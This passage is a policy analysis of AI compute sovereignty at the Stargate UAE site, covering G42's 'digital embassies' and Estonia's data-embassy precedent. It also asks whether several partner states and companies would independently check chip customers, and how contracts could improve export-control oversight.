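*The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026) treats sovereignty as a range, from full domestic control to "managed interdependence" with foreign suppliers. Stargate UAE is somewhere in the middle. OpenAI offers its national partnerships as a way to build "sovereign AI capability" in coordination with the American government, a condition that is hard to reconcile with full sovereignty. Emirati officials told American officials in March that they wanted closer alignment with American technology while preserving "sovereign decision-making", according to The National.

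If a serious dispute led OpenAI and Oracle to leave, the UAE would still have the buildings, the electricity and probably the chips. G42's engineers could run open-weight models, including ones developed in Abu Dhabi. In October 2025, a G42 spokesperson said the company could safely both house and own the most advanced chips (Semafor, *G42 leans on security in US chip talks*, 2025). Owning the chips would matter in such a dispute, because a landlord that only rented space to Oracle could be left with empty halls.

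The UAE would lose OpenAI's models, Nvidia's support and future deliveries. The site could do useful work for several years but would fall further behind with each new generation of chips. Hosting and owning the site therefore give the UAE real control over the equipment already installed, but the United States has more control over future supplies. South Korea has neither kind of control at the site.

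In January 2026, G42 launched "digital embassies" for other governments, which it says let a country keep full legal authority over its data and AI systems wherever the hardware is (G42, 2026). A contract with G42 can't guarantee this, since the host state can still enter the building or cut off its power. Estonia addressed this problem by signing an agreement with Luxembourg that protects Estonian servers there much as diplomatic law protects an embassy. A Gulf host would need to make a similar promise, and the customer would have to trust the host to keep it in a crisis.

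### Do more partners mean better oversight?

Involving more partner states could increase scrutiny. An American operator has legal reasons to report a hidden Chinese customer that an Emirati owner might prefer to keep. A Korean shareholder might object to a military contract that the American operator and Emirati owner had both accepted. Common standards would also make it harder for a customer rejected in one country to move to another. G42 hopes that other members of Pax Silica will copy its monitoring system.

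The benefit depends on whether the partners check independently. Suppose that three companies each fail to spot 30% of false customers. If they work separately and make unrelated mistakes, all three will miss only:

**0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 ≈ 3%**

If two of the companies accept the first company's file without repeating the checks, the group will still miss 30%. Partners at a commercial site may well do this, because repeated checks cost money and delay sales. They also all earn more when the chips are in use.

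Responsibility can also be unclear. If Oracle noticed suspicious activity, it might have to tell OpenAI, G42, BIS and the Emirati authorities, and each could assume that another was investigating. The public does not know which of them would have to act first. Confidentiality clauses could stop a partner from warning the others.

The United States has the strongest legal tools of any outside government, but it may not use them well. The head of BIS described its enforcement staff as too small, according to The Capitol Forum's *Commerce Department's National Security Watchdog Grants UAE Firm* (2026). Just Security reports that, before the chip approvals of November 2025, Sheikh Tahnoon bought a half-billion-dollar stake in a cryptocurrency business founded by the families of President Trump and his envoy Steve Witkoff. The report gives no evidence that the purchase changed a licensing decision,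 but the purchase is still a good reason not to rely on one government's private assurances.

Adding partners would probably improve oversight only if their contracts gave them separate access to the evidence. For a data centre run jointly by Korean and Emirati companies, each owner could keep its own copy of the access logs, and both could pay for an outside auditor that neither could dismiss alone. The contract could also set a deadline for reporting a breach and name one authority to receive the reports. The two governments could settle these terms at very little cost before anyone chose a site.
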